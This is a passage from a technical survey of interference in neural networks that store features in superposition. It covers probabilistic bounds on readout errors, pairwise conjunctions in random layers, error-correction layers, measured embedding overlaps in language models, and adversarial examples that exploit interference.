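A feature that is almost always active contributes little variance, because pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is small when pⱼ is near 1. Suppose its overlap with feature i is 0.3 and it is active on 99% of inputs. The bias subtracts its average contribution of 0.297, leaving a standard deviation of 0.03. On the other 1% of inputs, the feature contributes nothing but the bias still subtracts 0.297, so the readout is about 0.3 too low. The inequality 1 + y ≤ e^y is loose for such features. Keeping the exact factor instead of applying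 the inequality gives a better bound, as does treating the feature's absence as the rare event.

### Large and heavy-tailed values

Feature values in a language model are rarely just 0 or 1. Let v be the value of a feature when it is active, with the same distribution for every feature. Each term p(e^(λaᵢⱼ) − 1 − λaᵢⱼ) in the Chernoff bound becomes

p(E[e^(λaᵢⱼv)] − 1 − λaᵢⱼE[v])

If v always lies between 0 and 1, this is no larger than before. Once the bias has removed the mean, the random dictionary can still have 24 active features on average with every interference below ½.

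The guarantee soon fails as feature values grow. In the random dictionary, a single feature with value 10 moves the readouts of about 140 other features by more than ½, because each feature's direction has an overlap above 0.05 with about 140 others. If such a feature has the same nonzero value on every input, the bias can remove its effect. If its value varies with a standard deviation of 3, an overlap of 0.1 leaves interference with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the readout.

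Heavy tails can make the Chernoff bound useless. Suppose v has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that it exceeds 5 about 0.7% of the time. Then E[e^(λaᵢⱼv)] is finite only if λaᵢⱼ is below 1. For the largest overlaps, λ must therefore be below 10, whereas the earlier calculation used 57. The resulting bound on one readout is no better than e^(−5), so a union bound over 100,000 readouts exceeds 1.

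The actual interference is worse in this case. Averaged over the random dictionary, each active feature on its own moves roughly 0.03 other readouts by more than ½. With 24 active features, this gives about 0.7 bad readouts per input, compared with a target of 0.01. For tails heavier than exponential, such as power laws, E[e^(λaᵢⱼv)] is infinite for every positive overlap. One can instead cap the values at some level B, apply the bound to the capped values with Bμ as the largest term, and add the probability that any value exceeds B. For exponential values and 24 active features, keeping that probability to 0.5% requires B to be about 8.5. One feature can then contribute up to 0.85 to a readout, so the method fails at this size for exponential values too.

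Unequal values also make weak features hard to find. Ruetz and Schnass analyse a decoder that selects the k readouts with the largest absolute values, for inputs whose active values have random signs. The decoder succeeds only if the weakest active feature stands out from the interference of the strongest ones. Their theorem therefore limits the frequency-weighted row sum in proportion to the square of the ratio of the smallest active value to the largest. For a tight frame of the size used here, with low enough coherence, the theorem allows about four active features if all active values are equal in size, but only 0.04 if the largest is ten times the smallest.

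## Interference when layers compute with features

A network has to compute new features as well as read the ones it stores. Interference matters more during computation because one badly wrong readout can make many outputs wrong. The usual test case is pairwise conjunction, in which the network takes m features with values 0 or 1 and computes, for every pair, whether both are active. The output for features i and j is the product xᵢxⱼ. A million features form about 500 billion pairs. When k features are active, k(k − 1)/2 of the outputs are 1 and the rest are 0.

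One neuron can compute the conjunction of two features exactly, as ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1), but computing every pairwise conjunction this way takes one neuron per pair. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that far fewer neurons are enough when the inputs are sparse.

### Neurons that read random subsets

Suppose first that the inputs are not in superposition, so each feature has its own input coordinate. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, which includes each feature with probability p. The neuron gives every feature in its subset weight 1 and has a bias of −1. After the ReLU, its output is the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if there are none. The readout for the conjunction of features i and j is the average output of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

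If both features are active, each of these neurons outputs 1 plus the number of other active features in its subset. If only one is active, the neuron outputs the number of others. If neither is active, the neuron outputs zero unless its subset contains at least two other active features. The table gives the average readouts for a million neurons with p = 0.01 and ten active features, where each pair of features shares about 100 neurons.

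| Active features in the pair | Correct output | Average readout |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.08 |
| One | 0 | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.004 |

The interference terms here are all zero or positive, so they cannot cancel each other. The interference is small because few of the 100 neurons have another active feature in their subsets, and averaging over the neurons makes it very unlikely that half of them do.

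In a layer of d neurons, a pair of features shares about p²d of them, so p can't be too small. It can't be too large either, because the interference is about kp. Hänni and colleagues set p to (log m)²/√d. For a fixed k, the interference is then of order 1/√d, ignoring powers of log m, and keeping it within a tolerance of ε requires on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons.

This result describes growth and doesn't give a usable size. For a million features, (ln m)⁸ is about 1.3 billion, and in a layer of 4,096 neurons the formula would set p to about 3, which is impossible for a probability.

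The guarantee holds for all k-sparse inputs at once. For a fixed input, the probability that the random subsets fail decreases faster than any power of m. There are at most about mᵏ k-sparse inputs, so if k stays constant while m grows, a union bound shows that with high probability the subsets work for all of them.

### Inputs in superposition

When the features share dimensions, a neuron can only add up their readouts, not their true values. Its weight vector is the sum of the roughly pm feature directions in its subset, so its total includes the interference on all of those features' readouts.

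For random directions, the summed weight vector has length about √(pm), so the interference on it is typically about √(pmk/d). When p is near 1/√d, this is small only if d^(3/2) is much larger than mk, so for fixed k the width d must grow like m^(2/3). The abstract of the 2024 paper gives the same width up to logarithmic factors, but its theorem for this case gives a smaller width, of order √m/ε².

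### Random weights already represent the conjunctions

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a layer can represent every conjunction without being trained or designed to. Each neuron has independent, normally distributed weights and no bias. To read the conjunction of features i and j, one adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights on i and j have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of the others, and rescales the result.

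If feature i is inactive, its weights have no effect on the neurons' outputs. The signs of those weights are then random relative to the outputs, so the sum averages to zero. If both features are active, two weights of the same sign reinforce each other, while weights of opposite sign partly cancel. The input therefore varies more widely in neurons whose two weights have the same sign, and a wider spread produces a larger average output after a ReLU. This makes the sum positive on average, and the rescaling sets that average to 1.

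With k active features, the average contribution of one neuron to this sum is about 0.25/√k, and its random part has size √(k/2). Adding up d neurons and rescaling leaves a typical error of about 2.8k/√d. This error grows in proportion to k, rather than √k as in plain readouts, because the difference between the two groups of neurons shrinks as more features become active. For ten active features out of a million, roughly 180,000 neurons would put all 500 billion readouts on the correct side of 1/2 with 99% probability, for an input fixed in advance.

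The result extends to inputs in superposition, as long as the activation vectors all have nearly the same length. The number of features can then be any fixed power of d, so the m^(2/3) above comes from the subset construction rather than the task.

A linear probe, a readout that a researcher fits to a network's activations, can therefore find a conjunction that no later layer uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain reports that probes on language models recover the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of features.

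### The exact law of the readouts

Li and colleagues found the exact number of dimensions d, to leading order, that the activation vector h needs for pairwise conjunction to start working. This differs from the neuron counts above because each pair here has its own neuron. They use the same layer as in their worst-case result. It compares the sum rᵢ + rⱼ with a threshold of 3/2, midway between the correct sums for one and two active features.

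For directions with independent normal coordinates of variance 1/d and a random support, the readouts have the joint distribution

rᵢ = H + σ(Zᵢ − Z̄) if feature i is active

rⱼ = σZⱼ if feature j is inactive

The Z's are independent standard normal variables, and Z̄ is the average of the k Z's that belong to active features. H, the squared length of h divided by k, is close to 1, and σ = √(kH/d).

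With h fixed, the readouts of the inactive directions are independent normal variables with variance σ² = ‖h‖²/d, because those directions are independent of h. The active directions sum to h, so their readouts sum to ‖h‖² = kH. Each active readout is therefore H plus a deviation, and the deviations sum to zero. These results are exact for any d.

All 500 billion sums in the example come from a million readouts, so if one active feature has an unusually high readout, every pair that contains it is closer to an error.

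### Two meanings of success

One could require that the expected number of wrong outputs tends to zero, or that all outputs are correct with probability tending to 1. These requirements need different numbers of dimensions for pairs of features, but Li and colleagues show that they need the same number for reading single features.

The pairs most likely to fail have exactly one active feature. For each such pair, the sum has mean 1 and variance about 2k/d, so it exceeds 3/2 with probability roughly e^(−d/(16k)). There are k(m − k) of these pairs, so the expected number of errors tends to zero once d is above 16k ln(k(m − k)).

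Whether all outputs are correct depends only on the extreme readouts. Let s₁ = √(2 ln k) and s₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)), which are roughly the largest values among k and among m − k standard normal variables. The largest active readout is about 1 + √(k/d)·s₁, and the largest inactive one is about √(k/d)·s₀. Their sum is below 3/2 if d > 4k(s₁ + s₀)².

The threshold need not be 3/2, and as with single features, a higher one does better. It must be above 1 + √(k/d)(s₁ + s₀), the largest sum for a pair with one active feature, and below 2 − 2√(k/d)·s₁, the smallest sum for a pair with two active features. Such a threshold exists if d is greater than k(3s₁ + s₀)².

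The table gives all four results. The third column applies when ln k is small compared with ln m, and the last column uses the full formulas with 32 active features out of a million.

| Requirement and threshold | Dimensions | For small k | k = 32, m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors vanish, threshold 3/2 | 8k(s₁² + s₀²) | 16k ln m | 8,800 |
| All outputs correct, threshold 3/2 | 4k(s₁ + s₀)² | 8k ln m | 8,000 |
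| Expected errors vanish, best threshold | 2k(√2·s₁ + √(s₁² + s₀²))² | 4k ln m | 5,900 |
| All outputs correct, best threshold | k(3s₁ + s₀)² | 2k ln m | 5,500 |

In the small-k limit, the best threshold is close to 2. This doubles the room for error on pairs with one active feature and divides the required dimension by four. The four numbers are much closer together at the size in the last column, because ln k is a quarter of ln m there.

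At that size, reading every feature separately takes only about 2,000 dimensions. A network that first recovered the features exactly and then combined them would therefore need fewer dimensions than one that computes the conjunctions directly. This advantage disappears in the small-k limit.

### Rare draws with very many errors

The gap between the two requirements comes from rare draws of the dictionary and input in which very many outputs fail together. Suppose d = 12k ln m, where the coefficient 12 lies between the limits of 8 and 16 for a threshold of 3/2. A pair with one active feature fails if its two readouts are too high by a combined √(3 ln m) standard deviations. A given pair is most likely to fail with each readout contributing half of this excess.

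Ignoring smaller factors, one readout is that high with probability m^(−3/8), so the chance that any of the k active readouts is that high is about k·m^(−3/8), which is close to zero for small k. But when this happens, about m^(5/8) inactive readouts are also that high, and each forms a failing pair with the active feature. Multiplying the two gives these draws' contribution to the average number of errors, k·m^(1/4), which grows without limit even though almost every draw has no errors.

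Li and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation. Because they had the exact law, they could sample the k active readouts and the few most extreme inactive ones without building a dictionary, which let them simulate extremely large dictionaries. With 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁶⁴, in about 6.6 million dimensions, every output was correct in all 4,096 draws. Yet the expected number of errors per draw, which they calculated from the exact law, was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

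The effect is milder at less extreme sizes but can still mislead. In one setting, with 1,024 active features out of about a trillion and a threshold near the best one, the outputs were fully correct in 97% of draws. The average number of errors estimated from the draws was 0.06, but the true average was 0.33.

The average error rate is even more misleading. At a smaller dimension, the same layer made at least one mistake on 85% of draws, yet the expected fraction of wrong outputs was 7 × 10⁻²². The fraction is so small because nearly all pairs have no active feature, and those pairs are easy to get right. The average error rate tends to zero whenever d/k tends to infinity, however many features there are.

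The formulas for d also give only the midpoint of a gradual transition. With a trillion features and 1,024 active, a 99% chance of a fully correct output requires about 1.5 times the dimension at that midpoint.

In proofs, applying the union bound to the readouts works better than applying it to pairs. A union bound over pairs adds up the failure probabilities of all the outputs, which gives the expected number of errors. It therefore can't certify a layer with fewer than 16k ln m dimensions when the threshold is 3/2. A bound on the m readouts, with separate limits for active and inactive features, can certify one with as few as 8k ln m.

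### Directions that are not Gaussian

The expected-count result at a threshold of 3/2 also holds for dictionaries whose directions have independent, sub-Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and variance 1/d. Li and colleagues prove that the failure probability of a pair with one active feature is still e^(−d/(16k)) to leading order in the exponent for these dictionaries. The expected number of errors therefore vanishes once d exceeds 16k ln(km) by any fixed percentage. The result also holds when most coordinates are zero, provided that each direction has enough nonzero ones.

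They leave open whether the sharp transition for all outputs being correct is the same without normal coordinates, because its proof relies on the joint law above. A simpler argument shows that the same number of dimensions is enough for directions whose coordinates are +1/√d or −1/√d at random. The Hoeffding bound for randomly drawn directions limits the chance that a given readout is too high by t to e^(−dt²/(2k)). Applying it to the k active readouts with one limit and to the m − k inactive ones with another gives 4k(s₁ + s₀)² dimensions, as in the Gaussian case. It remains unproved that the layer fails with fewer.

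Neither argument applies to correlated directions or to directions that a network has learned.

### From one layer to many

For a later layer to use the conjunctions, the network has to write each one into an activation vector with its own direction. This requires many more dimensions because the number of active features grows. With 32 active inputs there are 496 active pairs, and reading each of the 500 billion possible pairs with a threshold of 1/2 takes about 8 × 496 × ln(5 × 10¹¹), or 107,000 dimensions. Repeating the step would give about 123,000 active pairs of pairs. A deep network can therefore compute only a selection of conjunctions, chosen so that few are active at a time.

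Errors also carry over from one layer to the next. If a layer passes on a readout of 1.1 instead of 1, the next layer starts with that error and adds its own interference. Hänni and colleagues note that errors can grow exponentially with depth if nothing removes them. A neuron with a hard threshold removes small errors because it outputs exactly 0 or 1. But if interference wrongly pushes its input over the threshold, the neuron writes a feature that should be absent. That feature then adds interference to every later readout and gives a wrong input to every neuron that uses it.

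Interference in later layers depends on interference in earlier ones. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later layers read from the same total. If an overlap with an active direction raises the readout of feature i in one layer, it raises the readout again in the next, as long as both directions are still in use. These errors have the same sign, so they do not average out. Knowing that a readout was too high also gives us information about the dictionary, so we can no longer treat the directions involved as fresh random draws.

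Li and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing an idealised run, in which every earlier output is correct. The active features at each step then depend only on the input, not on the dictionary. The directions are therefore still independent of the active set, so the interference on each neuron is normally distributed, as before, and a union bound limits the chance that any neuron makes a mistake in the idealised run. If no neuron does, the real run is identical to the idealised one, because the first layer is correct, so the second layer receives the correct input, and so on.

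For neurons that compute pairwise conjunctions with a threshold of 3/2, the resulting requirement is

d ≥ (1 + c) · 16K ln Q

where Q is the total number of neurons in the circuit, K is the largest number of active directions in the stream at any point, and c is any positive constant. Every output in the circuit is then correct with probability at least about 1 − Q^(−c).

Depth affects the required dimension mainly through K. For example, suppose a circuit has ten layers with a million conjunctions each, and 32 features are active in the input and 32 in the output of every layer. If all these features stay in the stream, the last layer reads from 320 active directions, and the formula gives about 83,000 dimensions before the margin c. If the network erases each set of features after its last use, only 32 are present at a time, and about 8,300 dimensions are enough.

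Features that a layer never reads also count towards K. In the one-layer results, independent random content in the activation vector multiplies the required dimension but doesn't change the logarithms. If the features that a layer reads make up a quarter of the active directions, the layer needs four times as many dimensions as it would if only those features were active.

The theorem requires every output to have its own independent random direction and every neuron to apply a hard threshold with a fixed margin. The argument stops at the first mistake, so it bounds the probability of a mistake but not the damage that follows. The theorem also does not apply to networks that pass on approximate values.

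### Error correction

For networks that pass on approximate values, Hänni and colleagues insert layers solely to reduce the errors in the readouts. Such a layer gives each feature a new code, which is a random set of neurons, each with a random sign. A neuron adds up the readouts of all features whose codes include it, multiplied by the corresponding signs, and rounds the total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. Eight ReLUs can implement the rounding as a staircase function that is flat within 1/3 of each whole number.

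If all the readouts were exact, each total would be a whole number, so rounding removes the errors that reach a neuron if they add up to less than 1/3. The new code still has interference because the codes of different features overlap. This interference is of order √(k/d), up to a logarithmic factor, for any incoming errors below that limit. Errors therefore no longer accumulate from layer to layer.

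Each neuron belongs to the codes of about m/√(dk) features. The errors in these features have random signs, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of features. For fixed k, each incoming error can therefore be at most of order d^(1/4)/√m. Readouts from an earlier layer usually have errors of at least 1/√d, so the layer can handle them only if m is at most of order d^(3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is much less than the exponential number of features that a layer can store.

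The constants are also large. With ten features active out of a million, this construction needs about 900,000 dimensions, by a rough calculation, for all the rounding to succeed with 99% probability. That is almost one dimension per feature, so the construction saves few dimensions unless the dictionary is much larger.

The features also have to be binary. A feature with a true value of 0.4 has no gap around it to separate signal from error, and the staircase would round it to 0. The number of active features, k, must also be below about d^(1/3), or too many of them share a neuron. Finally, the random signs must be independent of the incoming errors. The proof treats those errors as fixed and draws new signs for each layer, but training adjusts all the layers of a real network together.

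Hänni and colleagues alternate error-correction layers with conjunction layers to construct networks that compute any circuit of pairwise logical operations with m features per layer. The networks are correct on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which every layer of the circuit has at most k active features. Their width is of order m^(2/3)k², ignoring logarithmic factors. The circuit's depth can be any fixed power of m, and the network is twice as deep. As weak evidence that real networks correct errors, Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model GPT-2 small in which moving the activation vector a short distance barely changed the output.

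Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, reduce the width further with a construction that removes all noise by thresholding after each stage. It computes any chosen list of M conjunctions with order √M·log M neurons when at most two inputs are active, but the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the number of active inputs. They also prove that no network with a constant number of bits per parameter can do much better. Specifying an arbitrary list takes order M log M bits of parameters, so a layer needs at least order √(M log M) neurons, and n neurons can compute at most order n²/log n features. The random layers above represent more conjunctions than this because they always represent the same complete list, and the readout vectors, which are not included in the neuron count, contain the information about which pair to read.

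## Whether trained networks meet the assumptions

The bounds so far assume that overlaps are small and that either the feature directions or the active features are random. Trained networks often nearly meet the first assumption, with overlaps a few times larger than those of random directions. They are further from meeting the second, because training fits the directions to the data and makes overlaps depend on which features occur together.

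Most measurements are of directions that researchers can read directly from a network's weights. In a language model, these include the token embeddings, one vector for each word or word piece (token) in the input vocabulary, and the rows of the output layer, one for each token the model might predict next. Treating tokens as features means researchers don't have to discover the features first.

### Overlaps in language models

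Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the output layers of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They rescaled every row to length 1 and averaged the squared overlap over all pairs. The average was roughly proportional to 1/d, although the data were noisy and the paper did not fit a line to them. Every token had a row of nonzero length, so these models represent far more tokens than they have dimensions.

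Random directions follow the same 1/d trend in mean squared overlap, but so would many other arrangements, such as rows that overlapped three times as much as random ones at every width. For a numerical bound, we need the constant as well as the trend.

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) reports the mean overlap plus two standard deviations for the input embeddings of 45 models. For random directions this quantity is 2/√d, however many directions there are. In 31 of the models it is below 0.1, but we estimate that this is still between 1.4 times the random value, for Microsoft's Phi 2, and 4.5 times, for Meta's Llama 2 70B.

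In the other 14 models, the figure is above 0.2, and the average overlap is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. The embeddings in these models share a large common component. With an average overlap of 0.1, ten active features would raise a readout by about 1, and a bias could cancel this only if the number of active features hardly varied. Nearly all of the 14 models use a single matrix for both the embeddings and the output layer, but a few use separate matrices.

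For dictionaries estimated by sparse autoencoders, the closest evidence is the comparison by Borobia and colleagues described earlier, in which 40 released dictionaries and weight matrices came within 20% of the minimum. They read out each feature with the vector that minimises its interference, which largely removes the effect of a common component. A plain inner product with the feature direction would pick up more interference.

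### The count for Llama 2 7B

Llama 2 7B has 32,000 token embeddings in 4,096 dimensions. Guha concludes that training packs far more nearly orthogonal directions into this space than a random draw could. With a tolerance of ε = 0.0645 for this model, a standard form of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss bound, m ≤ e^(dε²/C) with C = 8, allows only about 8 directions. To check whether this constant was too cautious, Guha drew 1,000 random sets at each of several sizes, recorded the smallest maximum overlap for each size, and fitted C ≈ 3.03. This raises the limit to 277 directions, still far below 32,000.

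The comparison fails because it uses two different measures of overlap. The limit of 277 applies to random sets in which every overlap is at most 0.0645. For the embeddings, 0.0645 is the mean plus two standard deviations, so many pairs exceed it. If the overlaps were normally distributed, nearly 12 million of the 512 million pairs would exceed it. The largest overlaps are between related tokens such as "cat" and "Cat".

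| 32,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions | Root-mean-square overlap | Mean plus two standard deviations | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.0156 | 0.031 | about 0.094 |
| Llama 2 7B embeddings | at least 0.029 | 0.0645 | above 0.0645 |

Random directions would do even worse on the same test. Their mean plus two standard deviations is 0.031, and at ε = 0.031 the fitted formula gives a limit of about four directions, but one can draw any number of random directions without changing the 0.031.

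On the same measure, the embeddings overlap about twice as much as random directions. The table's lower limit of 0.029 follows from the reported figure alone. That figure is a + 2s = 0.0645, where a is the mean and s is the standard deviation, so a² + s² is at least 0.0645²/5. The root-mean-square overlap is therefore at least 1.8 times the random value and twice the Welch bound (0.0146). If these embeddings were the features of a layer, the mean squared interference from a random support would be at least 3.4 times as large as for random directions. A bias could remove part of this interference if some of the excess comes from a positive average overlap.

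Guha's other experiment starts with random vectors and adjusts them to reduce their largest overlaps. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the fit to the results gives a largest overlap of about 0.025, roughly a quarter of the value for random vectors. The embeddings of Llama 2 7B are not arranged like these optimised vectors.

Guha estimates from the same experiment that 40 million directions could fit in the model's space at a tolerance of 0.0645, an extrapolation far beyond the 32,000 vectors tested. A simpler formula that Guha fitted to the same data gives about 2 billion.

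Embeddings are also indirect evidence about interference. Each position in a text receives only one token embedding, so the embeddings of different tokens are not added together at the input the way active features are. Guha treats it as a hypothesis that findings about embeddings extend to the features of later layers.

### How many features are active, and how often

The bounds depend strongly on the number of active features k, which we cannot count without knowing what the features are. A sparse autoencoder gives a count for each input, but its designer influences that count by limiting the number of active features or by penalising activity. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the guarantee that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary recovers real features holds only if the limit or penalty suits the true number of active features, although simulations showed some flexibility.

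An error in k, the number of active features, can change how many readouts are wrong. With 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, as in the earlier examples, all readouts are on the correct side of 1/2 on at least 99% of inputs when 24 features are active on average. When 100 are active, about 70 inactive features read above 1/2 on a typical input.

We know more about frequencies, at least for tokens. Liu and colleagues counted tokens in four text collections, using the vocabulary of each of the four model families. In all 16 cases, a token's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the 100 most common would then make up about 45% of the text. A model that gives every feature the same probability p therefore describes tokens poorly, and probably other features too.

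Unequal frequencies raise the variance of interference only if the common features have large overlaps. Training appears to prevent such overlaps in toy models. Liu and colleagues trained small networks to compress 1,000 features, whose frequencies fell with rank, into 10 to 100 dimensions. To keep rare features from disappearing, they modified training to push every direction towards length 1. The common features ended up with slightly longer directions, and their mean squared overlap was close to the Welch bound. When frequencies were similar, the common features' overlaps were also more uniform in size than those of random directions.

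Rare features overlapped more. Their mean squared overlaps were all above 1/d and in some networks were close to 1, which means that many directions were almost parallel. Such a network can have low average interference and still confuse two rare features almost completely. This would barely affect a bound averaged over inputs, because rare features contribute so little to the average.

### Correlated features

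The variance formula for correlated features depends on whether features that occur together have overlaps of the same sign with a third feature. Experiments appear to disagree on how training arranges correlated features. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features in toy models tended to get orthogonal directions, while in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, words that often occur together got overlapping directions.

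The difference depends on how much the features vary separately. Suppose two features have equal variance and correlation ρ. If a network stores only their sum, it loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of their total variance. At ρ = 0.95 this is 2.5%, so giving both features the same direction saves a dimension and loses little variance. At ρ = 0.5 it is 25%, and the network can no longer recover which of the two was active. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* attributes the earlier result to data like the second case.

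Olah and colleagues studied mutually exclusive features in a toy model with two sets of 100 features, where each input used features from only one set. Overlaps between the sets varied more than overlaps within a set, and some were large and negative. A ReLU removes negative interference, so these negative overlaps do little harm as long as the two sets are never active on the same input.

Related features can also share a small part of the space. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives an example in which the features for a hand game lie in one subspace and the features for a coin lie in another, orthogonal to the first. The hand game features overlap heavily with each other but not at all with the coin features. If the directions were random, every pair would have a small overlap.

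Image classifiers allow a test in which the feature directions are known. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. The output layer's vectors, one for each class, serve as the feature directions. The table shows the results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with the average overlap of random directions added for comparison. Agreement is the correlation between the overlaps in networks trained from different random seeds.

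| Dimensions | Average absolute overlap, trained | Average absolute overlap, random | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The overlaps in trained networks depend on the data, which the random model rules out. The same classes overlap in every network, and the overlaps follow visual similarity, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to unrelated classes. If the directions were independent and random, the agreement between networks would be near zero. A test of the overlaps' average size would miss this dependence and suggest that the random model is safe to use, because the trained overlaps are slightly smaller than random ones.

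When the data has no correlations, the pattern of interference varies from one network to the next. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model twice, with 100 independent features in 20 dimensions, and the interference in one run was unrelated to that in the other. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy classifiers, which had seven classes in two dimensions, independent inputs gave a different arrangement for each seed, but inputs correlated in a ring gave nearly the same arrangement every time. Random directions are therefore a better model for largely unrelated features than for related ones.

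A trained network's activations may also occupy fewer dimensions than the layer has. In a vision transformer with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer, Stevinson and colleagues found that 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in its activations. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced that number to 6. If features were spread randomly over 29 dimensions instead of 384, typical interference would be 3.6 times larger. That network only had to distinguish ten classes, so the effect may be much weaker in a language model, but a bound that uses the layer's full width could still underestimate interference.

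### Where training leaves interference

Training reduces interference to the extent that the interference increases the loss on the training data, so large overlaps can remain between features that seldom matter together. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found clear cases in a one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions, 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters.

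In one example, the network completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". The embedding of "IN" contributes directly to this prediction. Its inner product with each output row raises or lowers the score of the corresponding token. This inner product is largest for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This interference can only worsen the predictions, but it rarely changes them much because other parts of the network give "utions" a low score.

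To study such effects across the whole network, Turner and colleagues rewrote it as 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They scored each connection for *effectiveness* and *helpfulness*. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the connection changes the output probabilities, averaged over the training text. Helpfulness is how much removing the connection raises the loss, so it is negative for a harmful connection.

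The largest connections were not reliably useful, but in a sample of 1,111 connections, nearly all of the most effective ones were helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful one had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Removing the least effective 70% of all connections raised the loss by 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3.

The last result is encouraging for probabilistic bounds. If the effects of the more than 200 million removed connections had mostly pointed the same way, removing them together would probably have done more damage. So on ordinary text, the many small effects seem either to cancel or to make no difference where they occur.

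A bound that assumes random directions does not account for this benefit, because it treats a large overlap between "IN" and "utions" like any other, so it may overestimate the harm on ordinary text. On unusual text it can underestimate the harm, because interference that never appeared in the training data did not add to the training loss. The evidence comes from one very small network whose training loss was still falling when training stopped, so the proportions may differ in large models.

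### Attacks that exploit interference

An attacker can look for inputs on which interference adds up. Suppose the attacker may change every feature value slightly, as long as the vector of changes has length at most ε. The most damaging attack on the readout of feature i changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with wᵢ. It moves the readout by

ε · √(Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²)

where the sum includes feature i itself. If all directions were orthogonal, the readout would move by ε. In a tight frame of unit vectors the sum is m/d, so the readout moves by √(m/d) times ε. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the attack is about 16 times stronger than it would be without superposition.

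Elhage and colleagues used attacks of this form on their toy models. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* points out that compressed sensing guarantees recovery with high probability under random conditions, not adversarial ones. Some guarantees cover every sparse input, including those chosen by an adversary. But they would not cover an attack that gives every feature a small nonzero value, because the input would no longer be sparse.

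Stevinson and colleagues tested whether attacks found by a standard search method use interference in this way. In their toy classifiers, the inputs provide evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. To change the network's answer from class s to class t, the best attack changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and wₜ − wₛ. The attacks found by the search matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the network had one dimension per class, the directions became orthogonal and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

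The same experiments explain why an attack on one network sometimes works on another. Attacks transferred between networks with different seeds 5% of the time when inputs were independent and 98% of the time when correlations forced the networks into the same arrangement.

In the vision transformers, many layers separate the pixels from the class vectors, so the prediction is less exact. Stevinson and colleagues measured how each attack changed the scores of classes other than the source and the target, and compared these changes with the overlaps in the output layer. For ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. An attack that changed the classification from truck to car, for instance, also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses. These side effects largely disappeared when the narrow layer had enough dimensions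 to separate the classes.

These results show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, which is all that Stevinson and colleagues claim. Networks have other weaknesses, so the results do not show that superposition causes most adversarial examples. The vulnerability still matters for the bounds, because they cover random inputs and not inputs chosen by an adversary.

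### New combinations of features

Inputs can depart from the training data without an attack, for example when a user combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* notes that interference that supports the signal under the training correlations becomes imperfectly aligned with it when those correlations change.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether overlaps predict which combinations a model gets wrong. The researchers started with small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial task in which the network turns commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions. They varied the share of possible commands in the training data from 4% to 80% while keeping the number of training examples fixed. They averaged the activation vectors for each word and scored each command by the absolute overlaps among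 its words' average vectors. These vectors were more nearly orthogonal in networks trained on a larger share of the commands. Within a single network, the model made more errors on commands whose words overlapped more, even among commands of the same length.

Lu and colleagues then tested Llama-3.2-3B, a language model from Meta, on questions that take two steps, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They used only questions whose two steps the model could answer separately. For each question, they compared the activation vectors of the two single steps, then ranked the questions by overlap. When they grouped questions by this ranking, overlap and accuracy had a correlation of −0.855. Overlap computed from only the English question and a sample of text in another language also predicted which facts the model failed to recall in that language.

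A correlation between groups of questions is usually stronger than one between individual questions, so −0.855 overstates how well one could predict a single answer. The vectors also represent whole questions, which may contain many features. Lu and colleagues had to subtract the average for each type of question before the overlaps became informative. Two steps with similar vectors might also be hard to combine for reasons other than interference. For example, the SCAN results suggest that too little training on varied combinations could produce both the overlaps and the errors.

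If interference is the cause, the result shows a weakness in a bound that averages over all inputs. Failures would be concentrated on particular pairs of features, so anyone who needs such a pair would encounter them repeatedly. Lu and colleagues sum the absolute overlaps of only the few features relevant to a question. This sum resembles the earlier worst-case sums, but it covers so few features that it can be small enough to be informative.

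### What toy networks learn in place of random weights

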